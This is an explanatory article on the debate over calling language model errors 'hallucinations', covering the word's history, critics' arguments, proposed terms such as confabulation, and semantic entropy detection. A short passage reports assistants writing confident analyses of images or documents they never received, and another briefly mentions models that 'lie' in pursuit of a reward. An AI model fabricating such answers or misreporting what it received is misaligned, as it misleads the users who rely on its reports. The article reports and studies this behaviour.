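# The dispute over the word "hallucination" for language model errors, and the terms proposed to replace it

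## What "hallucination" refers to and how the word came into use

"Hallucination" is the common name for output from a language model that is false or that departs from the source text the model was given. Language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers had used the word for years before the general public took it up, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics object that using the word describes a machine as if it had a mind and groups together errors with little in common. Some of them want to replace it with "confabulation", "bullshit" or "fabrication". Others prefer a pair of technical terms, "faithfulness" and "factuality", and still others would keep "hallucination" but define it more tightly.

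### How a language model produces text

A model builds its output out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it adds them one at a time. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained the procedure with a toy model whose tokens are single letters. The toy has only four of them, "h", "e", "l" and "o", and its whole training text is the word "hello". After the letter "h", the untrained model assigns a score to each letter that might follow: 1.0 to "h", 2.2 to "e", −3.0 to "l" and 4.1 to "o". A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

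$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of letter $i$, and the sum runs over all four letters. This gives "o" a probability of about 84% and "e" about 13%. But the training text has "e" in that position, so the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the score of "e" (to 2.3, say) and lower the others. After many of these corrections over a very large body of text, the model's probabilities reflect what people tend to write in a given context.

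The model generates text by the same process, but without the corrections. It takes in some opening text and computes probabilities for the next token. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The most likely continuation is not necessarily sensible or true. When Karpathy trained a network on the essays of the investor Paul Graham and set the temperature close to zero, it produced an endless loop about things that "were all the same thing that was a startup".

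Today's models are vastly larger than Karpathy's and have a different internal design, and developers train them further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. They still typically write one token after another. Much of what they write is true, because much of what people write is true and because the later training favours correct answers. Errors are more likely on subjects that the training text barely covers, since the model still assigns a probability to every token and the program still draws one. For example, a model can easily reproduce the standard form of a legal citation (two parties, a volume, a court, a year), but it can reproduce the details of a particular case only if training has fixed them in its internal numbers. Otherwise, it still produces a citation in the standard form, but without the correct details.

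*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American essay by critics of the word "hallucination", states that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true". This is true of the basic loop of predicting and sampling text, but engineers can add checks around it. The University of Cambridge (2023) described one such effort, called grounding, in which developers compare outputs with reliable sources or web searches.

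Supplying a document does not remove the problem. When a user asks for a summary of an article, the article (which the researchers call the source) becomes part of the text that the model continues. This makes tokens that fit the article more probable, but everything the model learned in training still affects the result. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, identified a further cause in the training examples. Researchers often built large collections by pairing texts according to some rule of thumb, so the text the model was supposed to learn to write contained facts that its paired source did not. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information that is not in the source.

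### Three outputs that go by the name

In 2023 a US law firm used ChatGPT for legal research and cited court cases that did not exist. Invented citations have since become the standard example of a hallucination, and detecting such a citation requires looking for the case itself.

A summary that adds a detail fails in a different way. Ji and colleagues give a source text reporting that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready that year, "although clinical trials have already started". The summary reads: "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." The source does not mention China, so a reader can tell from the article alone that the detail came from somewhere else, without knowing whether China had begun trials. Ji and colleagues point out that such an addition may be correct, and may even make the summary more informative.

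In the last example, also from their survey, a model asked about the Dow Jones Industrial Average responded that it is an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes". It is an index of the shares of 30 companies. The model was not given an article to work from, so its answer can only be checked against facts about the world.

### From blundering to seeing things

The English word is much older than its medical meaning. It comes from the Latin *alucinari*, to wander in mind or talk idly. According to *Can a chatbot hallucinate?*, an article on Grammarphobia, a blog about the English language, the English verb first meant to be mistaken. The earliest example the article gives is from a 1540 satirical broadside, whose author promised notes so that the careless reader would not stumble or "hallucinate" in his learned prose. For a few decades in the seventeenth century the verb could also mean to deceive.

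"Hallucination" gained the sense of perceiving what is not there in 1646, when the physician Thomas Browne used it for vision that perceives objects wrongly, as distinct from blindness. The verb took on this sense later. The earliest medical example quoted on Grammarphobia is a 1919 newspaper account of a patient in a mental hospital. By then the old sense of blundering had faded, although some dictionaries still list a mistaken belief as a minor meaning of the noun.

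There is little evidence that the chatbot sense came from the sixteenth-century one, though the blog's description of it as reflecting the original meaning is a fair comparison of the two. Ji and colleagues justified the term with a definition from psychology, in which a hallucination is a percept that a waking person has without an appropriate stimulus from the outside world. They saw a likeness in the effect on an observer, since hallucinated text reads as though it were based on something real, just as a hallucination feels real to the person who has it. The psychiatric comparison that the word's critics attack therefore did not originate with them.

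### Two lines of descent in computing

Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found in early technical reports that computer scientists had coined the term more than once, in two fields that used it very differently. Popular histories tend to date its first use in computing too late. The language columnist Ben Zimmer pointed to Karpathy's 2015 post, while Ji and colleagues traced the word to a paper on face images from around 2000.

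In work on text, "hallucination" named a fault from the beginning. Tait's doctoral dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, submitted at Cambridge in December 1982, presented a program called Scrabble that condensed short texts. The word comes up in his criticism of an older program, FRUMP, which summarised stories from a news wire. Programs of this kind held ready-made patterns of what a text on a given topic would contain, and looked for the pattern that an incoming text followed. Tait's conference paper from the same year, *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, shows how this could go wrong. In its example, Jack picks a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" calls up patterns for eating in a restaurant, shopping in a supermarket and cooking in a kitchen, and the program has to discard the wrong ones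 as it reads on. Scrabble dropped a pattern once it had missed more of the text than it had predicted, so it dropped the restaurant pattern after the first sentence and the kitchen pattern after the third.

FRUMP could match a text to a pattern that the text did not follow. In a passage that Pearson quotes, Tait called this "the hallucination of matches", because the program had managed "to see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations". Tait was most troubled that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty when this happened. He thought it would probably be better for such a system to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. People make the same complaint about chatbots today, although FRUMP used hand-written patterns rather than anything like a modern language model.

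In work on images, "hallucination" referred to something useful. Eric Mjolsness wrote a thesis in 1985 on cleaning up fingerprint images. Pearson quotes his plan to first build a network that turns random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, then modify it to turn a smudged real print into a similar but clean one. Mjolsness called the first stage "hallucination", and its purpose was to produce patterns that were not in the input.

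The best-known paper in this line is *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000). Surveillance cameras often catch faces only a few pixels wide, and Baker and Kanade wanted to enlarge them. For each spot in the enlarged picture, their algorithm searched training photographs for the face that looked most similar at that spot in low resolution, and copied its fine detail. It then computed the image that best fitted both the copied detail and the blurred original. From several slightly shifted copies of a face measuring 12 by 16 pixels, it could produce one of 96 by 128. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote, and they meant this as a description of their success. On faces, the method beat a standard way of enlarging images by a wide margin, and with about 5,000 training samples it almost never did worse. It did do worse on miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor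 scenes, because it filled them in with details from faces.

In the paper, Baker and Kanade noted with satisfaction that the eyebrows and lips came out clearly "even though there is little evidence for them in the input". They also expected that people asked whether they had seen a face before would be much more confident if they saw the enlarged version, although the procedure had added no new information about the face. Users of language models now complain of similar output, in which plausible detail based on thin evidence is presented in a way that raises a person's confidence. Such detail suits someone sharpening a blurred picture, who wants a likely face, but a reader of a summary or a legal brief wants what the article or the court actually said.

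Tait's complaint came before the praise, so the word did not simply go from meaning a useful ability to meaning a fault. Both usages existed, and the second became dominant. Ji and colleagues record that image researchers also began to use "hallucination" for an error when captioning systems described objects that were not in the picture. As programs that generate text improved, far more people had reason to talk about the fault.

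### From departing from a source to being false

Karpathy's 2015 post uses the word in a way that falls between praise and complaint. He had trained a recurrent network (a design that carries an internal state from one character to the next) on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, and it generated imitation articles with headings, markup and links. One link led to a Yahoo address. "The model just hallucinated it," he wrote with apparent amusement, and he captioned a page of fake mathematics "more hallucinated algebraic geometry". Nobody had given the network an article to summarise or a sentence to translate, so the address was a hallucination because it did not exist, rather than because it departed from a source.

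Machine translation researchers soon used the word in a narrower and more serious sense. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". They showed that many common translation system designs could produce such output and that a simple search could find cases, and they worried about its effect on users' trust. Training on additional, artificially varied examples made the failure significantly less frequent. In an example from the survey by Ji and colleagues, a Chinese sentence about Michael going to the bookstore on Thursday becomes "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." This is an error because it doesn't match the source sentence, regardless of whether Jerry went to the bookstore.

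For several years this was the main meaning in research. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) collected definitions from the literature, and those from 2019 and 2020 mostly define the term relative to the input, as text that is fluent but unfaithful to the source, or information with no grounding in what the model received. A definition from 2017 is broader and covers content that is incorrect and unsupported by any information, so the idea of falsehood was already present. Summarisation researchers explicitly distinguished agreement with the source from agreement with the facts in 2020, but in their 2022 survey Ji and colleagues still gave the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

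That definition suits summarising and translating, since both tasks come with a source, but it fits question answering badly. Ji and colleagues found no settled definition for that task, and reported that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes being unfaithful to the source much the same as being wrong. Treating world knowledge this way seemed a small step in 2022, when answering open questions was one research task among several. Then ChatGPT was released to the public, and people used it largely to ask questions, usually without attaching a document.

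In January 2023, *The New York Times* explained that a chatbot might claim Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk, and that AI researchers called this generation of untruths "hallucination". When Grammarphobia discussed a reader's question about the word a few months later, no standard dictionary included the new sense. By the end of the year, the editors of the Cambridge Dictionary had added it and made "hallucinate" their Word of the Year. Their existing definition described people sensing "something that does not exist", typically because of illness or drugs. In the new sense, as the University of Cambridge announced it, an artificial intelligence that hallucinates "produces false information".

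The new Cambridge entry does not mention a source, so it covers different outputs from Ji and colleagues' definition. If China had in fact begun its vaccine trials, the summary that added them would be a hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definition but not under Cambridge's. Ji and colleagues also apply the word when a model recites a real person's telephone number from its training data, because the number is not in the source, whereas the dictionary's definition excludes correct numbers. Conversely, an accurate summary of a mistaken article contains false information, so it fits the dictionary's definition but not Ji and colleagues', because it is faithful to its source.

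## The argument that the word describes a machine as a mind

In ordinary English, a hallucination is something a person sees or hears that is not there, and most objections to the word start from that meaning. Neither Ji and colleagues' definition nor the Cambridge Dictionary's mentions seeing or hearing.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has repeatedly objected to the word. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, with a warning that such models were "prone to hallucinate text", and withdrew it two days later. After ChatGPT's release, Bender wrote that language models were not fit to replace search engines, partly because "they are designed to just make shit up". By April 2023 she was also criticising the word, which she told the columnist Ben Zimmer "suggests that the language model is having perceptions and experiences". She complained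 about it again in January 2024, when the American Dialect Society voted on its Word of the Year, as Zimmer (2024) confirmed in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*, a post to the society's mailing list.

Two years later, Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, went much further and denied that an AI system can "make up" facts or make mistakes at all. They think such language hides how much these systems differ from human cognition. By that stricter rule, Bender's own 2022 remark is anthropomorphic. The narrower argument about perception doesn't depend on this rule and is easier to assess.

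### Perception without a perceiver

The argument has three steps:

1. A hallucination is a perceptual experience that occurs without a stimulus to cause it.
2. A language model that works on text has no perceptual experiences.
3. So nothing that such a model produces is a hallucination, and the word misdescribes its output.

Step 1 matches the medical sense of the word. The word also has an older sense, blundering, but too few people know it to make much difference. Step 2 combines two claims, that a text model has no senses and that it has no experiences. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make both claims in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. They argue that when a model outputs a fictitious citation, it produces a statistically likely sequence of words and does not misperceive anything.

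The claim about senses is much easier to dispute than the claim about experience. A model that summarises an article does take something in, and Ji and colleagues' comparison with psychology works best in this case. The article corresponds to the stimulus, and an unsupported detail corresponds to a percept without a stimulus.

Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, rejects even the closest human parallel to a model's errors as a category error. Some hallucinations add a sensation to normal perception, as drugs can, while others fill a gap in it. People who see the front third of a car behind a building assume the rest is there, and on his account gap-filling hallucinations carry this normal habit to an extreme. In Anton-Babinski syndrome, for example, a profoundly blind person has a complete visual world. A model that writes fluently on a subject barely covered in its training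 text looks a little like this, but he argues that the model has no inner world for the invention to appear in.

If he is right, the conclusion in step 3 is true of the literal meaning of "hallucination", but someone who uses the word as a metaphor can accept that and keep using the word. To show that people should stop, the critics need a further premise, that listeners carry over part of the literal meaning and form false beliefs about the machine. Von Csefalvay supplies one by arguing that to say a faculty has gone wrong is to grant that it exists, so anyone who describes AI's flaws in human terms also describes its abilities in human terms. He adds that people who talk comfortably about AI hallucinations would delete a model without a qualm, although consistency would oblige them to think they were extinguishing a consciousness. He means this as a charge of inconsistency, but it is also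 some evidence that these people never drew the inference he worries about.

Defenders of the word can point to the many other words that computing has borrowed. A computer has a memory and can catch a virus, and nobody infers from these words that it remembers or falls ill as a person does. LaCroix and colleagues accept that borrowing can be productive. Psychologists' work on reward and learning influenced an algorithm for training machines, and neuroscientists later used the algorithm to explain what certain dopamine cells in the brain do.

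The comparison is flawed because a disk drive, unlike a language model, does not hold conversations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that fluent, responsive text creates, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think knowing that the other party is a program may not be enough to prevent it. A reader who already half-believes in a mind behind the text may well take "hallucinate" more literally than anyone takes "virus". But if the text creates most of the impression, one word may add very little to it, and only experiments on readers can show how much it adds.

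Another reply concerns models that take images as well as text, which can more plausibly be said to perceive. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, reports that when OpenAI asked its o3 model about images that the testers had removed, the model still gave an answer in 86.7% of cases. Describing a missing image is about as close as a program can come to a percept without a stimulus. But assistants do the same with documents that failed to upload, and Hetzscholdt attributes this to training that favours complete-looking answers over admitting that the file was unreadable. That explanation does not require the model to see anything. Image models therefore weaken the claim about senses but not the claim about experience.

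### Accurate the rest of the time

Oliver Bown, who studies creative uses of computers, objects to the word for a reason that does not depend on whether machines have experiences. In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, he describes asking GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that began "Development and the …". The model continued with "Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", but the subtitle belonged to a different paper on a related subject.

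Bown argues that calling an error a hallucination implies that the model portrays the facts accurately at other times. A person who hallucinates can return to ordinary perception, but the model has no such state because it never checks what it writes against the world, so it might be better to say that "everything GPT does is a hallucination". Critics writing in Scientific American similarly say that ChatGPT "never tries to represent the world". Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, compares the popular use of the word to a man saying that he sometimes eats pancakes when he never eats anything else. Pearson sees the word as an excuse, because people who use it acknowledge that the output is not fully trustworthy while suggesting that it is still a generally accurate report of reality.

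The complaint combines a claim about how models work with a claim about how often they are right. The first is correct about the basic loop of predicting and sampling tokens, which is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Experiments on what models represent internally would be needed to tell whether something inside the model differs between the two cases. The second claim fits a model on its own better than a product that searches the web before answering, and Bown himself expected web search to reduce the number of errors that reach users.

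The suggestion that false answers are the exception is sometimes correct, depending on the model and the questions. And if everything a model writes is a hallucination, the word can no longer distinguish the errors, which is what people need it for. By Bown's account, GPT-4 got only the subtitle wrong, and someone checking a bibliography needs a word for that part of the title. The complaint is right only in that "hallucination" gives a poor idea of why the true outputs are true.

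### A malfunction, or the design at work

In *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (United Nations University, 2025), Tshilidzi Marwala objects that the word makes an error sound like "an unknowable and uncontrollable glitch in an emerging consciousness". He attributes the error to the system's design. A system that works by likelihood cannot always distinguish a factual continuation from a merely plausible one, can treat rare facts as noise, and always gives an answer. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu made much the same point in *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023), citing ChatGPT's statement that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. They argued that the model was doing what its makers had designed it to do, which includes generating a guess when its training data is insufficient.

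This account of the causes is mostly right, but Marwala goes too far when he writes that a model has no inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know". Developers can train models to decline to answer, although Hetzscholdt describes this training as still uneven from one model version to the next.

The critics disagree about what the word gets wrong. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, a guide to replacing harmful or misleading terms in computing, recommends dropping "hallucinate" and notes that engineers call other software failures bugs. But a bug is a malfunction, and von Csefalvay argues that a model producing falsehoods is not malfunctioning, because its code and hardware work and it is sampling from the probabilities it learned. These positions can be reconciled, since an output can follow from the model's design and still fail the person who wanted a true answer.

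The word "hallucination" also probably doesn't have to suggest a breakdown. By von Csefalvay's own account, some human hallucinations come from the same gap-filling that helps people when part of a car is hidden. Writers can also use the word without suggesting a passing fault. The essay *What Large Language Models Know* describes "so-called hallucinations" as a by-product of the transformer, the design underlying large language models, and denies that they are accidental glitches. The "so-called" shows some unease with the word, but the sentence is clear. A writer worried about implying a breakdown can add a brief explanation.

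### Who answers for the error

Describing errors as illness can also make them seem excusable. Von Csefalvay compares this to the insanity defence, under which a defect of reason can relieve a person of legal responsibility, and he thinks the language of pathology invites the same leniency towards a machine that is not ill. Other critics are more concerned that the word excuses the machine's makers. The Inclusive Naming Initiative objects that it lets the makers and owners of language models evade responsibility, and Marwala makes the same objection about developers and companies.

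In November 2026 researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada made this charge against the industry's vocabulary as a whole, in a study in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The university's announcement, *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026), groups "hallucination" with "co-pilot", "robot rights" and "agentic AI". According to the announcement, these terms often divert attention from the specific causes of a system's behaviour and from the people and companies who make the decisions. The researchers object that "hallucination" suggests a chatbot with human-like qualities making a simple mistake, when false output is a systemic error for which a company should answer. Nicholas Vincent, a computing scientist who worked on the study, calls the language of AI "intentionally confusing".

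LaCroix and colleagues had introduced the term "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", earlier in the year. It describes a speaker who gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition and benefits from the familiar meaning, while remaining free to retreat to the definition when someone objects. The familiar meaning of "hallucination" suggests a mind, but a speaker who is challenged can say that the word only ever meant a kind of statistical error. Unlike Vincent, LaCroix and colleagues do not require that anyone intend the confusion. They hold speakers responsible for a foreseeable misunderstanding if the speakers could have coined a word without the same associations.

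Even deliberate double meanings are often harmless. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026) gives the example of a man who saw a sign for a meeting of the university's Origami Society and said he thought "they had folded years ago". The listener gets a pun like this by catching both meanings, whereas glosslighting works because the listener catches only one.

The origins of "hallucination" do not fit the pattern. Tait used the word in 1982 to criticise a program, and LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge this early history. They base their case on people continuing to use the word now that its effect on the public is predictable. It is also an odd word for a company to exploit, because it refers to the product's best-known fault, whereas "reasoning" and "agent" make a product sound capable. A company might still prefer to suggest a mind that errs rather than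 a program that fails, but this is speculation about motives.

Responsibility for a model's errors can clearly fall on someone other than the company that built it, but there is little evidence that the word "hallucination" causes this. When a customer relied on a false account of a refund policy from Air Canada's support chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Air Canada had little need for the metaphor of hallucination, which treats the machine as a patient rather than a responsible agent. In other cases users bear the burden, and Hetzscholdt lists sanctions in more than 2,000 court cases among the burdens that made-up answers place on people other than developers.

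LaCroix and colleagues quote Rehak, another critic of AI terminology, who holds that among specialists misleading terms are just technical vocabulary and "no harm is done". The problems start when the terms spread to people who do not know the definitions. Glassner likewise does not object to professionals using "hallucination" for a narrowly defined idea. LaCroix and colleagues reply that the boundary between expert and public language has mostly disappeared. They argue that such language circulated largely among experts until the 1990s, but press releases and headlines now draw on conference papers, so researchers can foresee that their terms will reach non-experts.

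Specialists can mislead themselves too. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", and warned that the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled. He suggested a meaningless label such as "G0034", so that the programmer would have to show that the code understood anything. "Hallucination" seems less dangerous, because it names an output that researchers dislike and does not credit the program with an ability. Specialists have more trouble with their own incompatible definitions of the word, which would be a problem even if it had no connection with minds.

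### People who hallucinate

The remaining complaint is that the word stigmatises people. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) make it in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, an editorial from the psychiatry department of the University of Florida, where they also call the word inaccurate. They had first proposed "AI confabulations" in a letter answering an article by the physician Teva Brender. As AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reported, Brender agreed that using "hallucination" for AI was stigmatising and "should be abandoned". But he noted that "confabulations" would also make the software sound alive. Hatem and colleagues accepted the point and settled on "AI misinformation". They also printed an answer from ChatGPT that recommended "misinformation".

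Hatem and colleagues' replacement term, "misinformation", covers less than "hallucination" because it excludes true details that a summary adds without support from its source. They also say that "hallucination" stigmatises AI systems as well as patients. This is hard to reconcile with their wish to avoid giving software lifelike characteristics, since a program without a mind cannot suffer from stigma.

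The complaint on behalf of patients is more serious, and it covers two possible harms. The word may trivialise a symptom of illness. Bender told Zimmer that she was concerned about "making light of what can be a serious mental health symptom". It may also lead readers to associate people who hallucinate with confident falsehood, which is closer to stigma in the usual sense. Hatem and colleagues report no survey of patients or the public that would show whether either happens. Unlike the other complaints, this one does not depend on whether readers understand how language models work, so explaining the technology better would not answer it.

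### If the metaphor is dead

A dead metaphor is an expression whose original comparison speakers no longer notice, such as the leg of a table. "Hallucination" shows signs of becoming one. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about language models, has observed people applying it to any mistake a model makes. LaCroix and colleagues point out that a speaker can now say that language models hallucinate without explaining anything, while someone who denies it has to explain a great deal. They also quote the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans" as an example of anthropomorphic language. But the headline is at least as good evidence that the metaphor is dying, because "hallucinate" here means "state falsehoods", even when applied to humans.

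If the metaphor is dead, the argument about perception fails, because step 1 no longer describes what the word means when people apply it to models. The charge of glosslighting also fails, because glosslighting depends on listeners still hearing the familiar meaning. The complaints that the word suggests a malfunction, or excuses the machine as if it were a patient, fail to the extent that they rely on the idea of illness.

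Part of Bown's complaint still holds, because any word for false outputs sets them apart from the rest, however the word got its meaning. But "error" and "fabrication" do this too, so replacing "hallucination" would help only if the new word covered true and false outputs alike, as "bullshit" is meant to in the Scientific American essay.

The complaint about responsibility also applies to other active verbs. Freire and colleagues note that an active verb can suggest an agent acting on purpose, as "says" does in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". "ChatGPT hallucinated a court case" and "ChatGPT fabricated a court case" both make the program the subject and leave out the company, and "fabricated" sounds more deliberate. A writer who wants readers to think about the company has to name it, whatever the verb.

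Whether the word adds to stigma depends partly on who still notices the metaphor. Programmers may have stopped noticing it, but psychiatrists still use "hallucination" for a symptom, and their patients also see the word in news reports about chatbot errors.

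## Confabulation as a replacement

Doctors who disliked "hallucination" proposed "confabulation," a term already used in medicine for a false account that a person gives without intending to deceive. A patient who has been in hospital for a month might sincerely describe what he did at the office yesterday, having filled a gap in his memory with something plausible without noticing. Confabulation occurs in dementia and in Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and after strokes and head injuries.

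Clinicians call confabulation "provoked" when a question triggers it, and healthy people can produce something like it on request. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), people answered questions whose answers they did not know. One reply about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts at 65, using the vocabulary of a real financial guide. Another, about a command in the database language SQL, was laid out like a correct explanation but described the wrong operation. Unlike a patient, these people presumably knew they were guessing, but their answers resembled a chatbot's errors in presenting wrong facts in the appropriate style.

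### The argument from psychiatry

The journalist Benj Edwards recommended "confabulation" for chatbot errors in spring 2023 because it captured the way a model fills gaps. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) made the medical case for the term later that year. Like other critics, Smith and colleagues objected that a language model has no sensory experiences, and they thought it more accurate to say that it "is making things up". A person who confabulates reconstructs something wrongly, influenced by existing knowledge and expectations, without recognising the mistake. Smith and colleagues thought this was a good match for a program that generates answers from patterns in its training text.

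Switching to "confabulation" does answer the argument about perception. A doctor has to find out what a patient sees or hears to identify a hallucination, but only has to compare the patient's account with the facts to identify a confabulation. Anyone can check a chatbot's output in the same way, whatever they believe about its inner life.

Smith and colleagues conceded that "confabulation" is less evocative than "hallucination" and that fewer people understand it, though doctors may already know the word. *Black Box Warning*, an article for infectious-disease physicians, described the errors as what AI specialists call hallucinations but clinicians "will better recognize" as confabulations. Its main example was a treatment plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and a fungal form of meningitis. The plan looked thorough, but it recommended starting antiretroviral drugs immediately,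 which a clinical trial had shown to increase deaths.

Smith and his co-authors also hoped that the word would suggest better designs. Confabulation often follows damage to the right side of the brain, and they compared a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, literal-minded and too sure of itself. In this analogy, a human supervisor supplies the missing right hemisphere. They denied meaning to anthropomorphise, but comparing a program to half a brain is a more elaborate human comparison than "hallucination". The analogy also adds little to the practical advice, since a hospital has reason to check the output of any error-prone software.

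### Thornton and Brender

In an August 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Joseph Thornton and his fellow University of Florida psychiatrists proposed "confabulation". They argued that the word matched clinical usage and would avoid adding to the stigma against people who hallucinate. They described confabulations as made-up but usually logical statements, such as citations of nonexistent references. They later recommended "AI misinformation" instead.

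Teva Brender objected that "confabulation" would also make the software sound alive. He based this on a definition of confabulating as generating "a false memory without the intention of deceit". He reasoned that intention implies goals and aims, which raises the question of whether the software is sentient.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition describes something unintentional, and that is also true of things without minds, such as avalanches. Calling something unintentional still hints at a mind, since people usually do so only where a listener might have suspected an intention. The other half of the definition, false memory, supports Brender better. A false memory requires someone who remembers, and a model that invents a court case is not misremembering one it read about.

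Thornton's point about stigma also has a problem, because confabulation is a symptom too. Smith and his co-authors list schizophrenia among the conditions behind both hallucinations and confabulations. The new word could offend fewer people at first because few members of the public know it, but that advantage would shrink if it caught on. Doctors are still debating the question. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, again defended "confabulation" as the better term to borrow and proposed dividing it into ordinary and delusional kinds.

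### NIST's broad definition

The most prominent official user of "confabulation" is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation as one of twelve risks and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". According to a footnote, some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because both anthropomorphise the software, which NIST also treats as a risk. The footnote does not address whether "confabulation" does the same, although Brender had raised the question a year earlier.

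NIST changed the label without narrowing what it covers. Its definition also includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same context. Under that definition, the summary that added China to a report on vaccine trials would arguably be a confabulation even if China had begun trials, though a clinician would not use the word for a true statement.

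There is little sign that other official bodies followed. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI does not mention "hallucination", as Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) noted in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. The guidance discusses how erroneous outputs affect reliability and trust.

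### An impulse to tell stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, wanted the new word because they thought the errors might have some value. People also fill gaps in what they know with coherent stories, which help them make sense of events and communicate. The paper therefore defined confabulation as a "narrative impulse" to make the available information into a consistent story, with invented details where necessary.

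To test this, they measured how closely a text resembles a story, a property they called narrativity. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labelled for storytelling, and used the probability it gave to "story" as a score between 0 and 1. They then scored replies from three dialogue datasets that separate hallucinated replies from truthful ones.

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
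|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies had the higher average in all three collections. But the difference was about half a standard deviation in the first two and only a tenth in HaluEval, the one collection whose false replies all came from a chatbot. Human participants wrote FaithDial's hallucinated replies, so that result may support the idea that people confabulate in stories, but it can't show that language models do.

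Sui and colleagues also reported that more story-like replies scored higher on an automatic measure of coherence. With more than 65,000 replies, the link was statistically significant, but the pseudo-R² of their statistical model, a rough measure of how much it explains, was only 0.004. They did not claim that storytelling causes coherence, and they left the question of whether readers benefit to later experiments. Their results cover language models from 2023 and earlier, and show at most that false replies read slightly more like stories, which doesn't help someone who needs a real court case.

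### Wrong answers that vary

In the same year, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave "confabulation" a much more exact meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the program draws. In their example, a user asks a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, a mutant protein, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

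They excluded systematic failures of reasoning, cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception. They argued that these have different causes and that putting them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful. However, they kept "hallucination" for the whole group, so they treated confabulation as one kind of hallucination rather than a replacement for the word.

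Their method for detecting confabulations, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning:

1. The program asks the model the same question several times (ten, in their main experiments), changing only the random seed.
2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
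3. The program works out the share of answers in each group and calculates the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose that six of ten answers about sotorasib name G12C, in various wordings, and four name G12D. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

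The result would have been 0 if all ten answers had meant the same thing, and about 2.30 if each had meant something different. Without the grouping step, ten wordings of a single answer would also have scored 2.30, making the model look very uncertain when it was only varying its phrasing.

This simpler version of the measure counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but GPT-4's probabilities were not available when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. The two versions performed about equally well.

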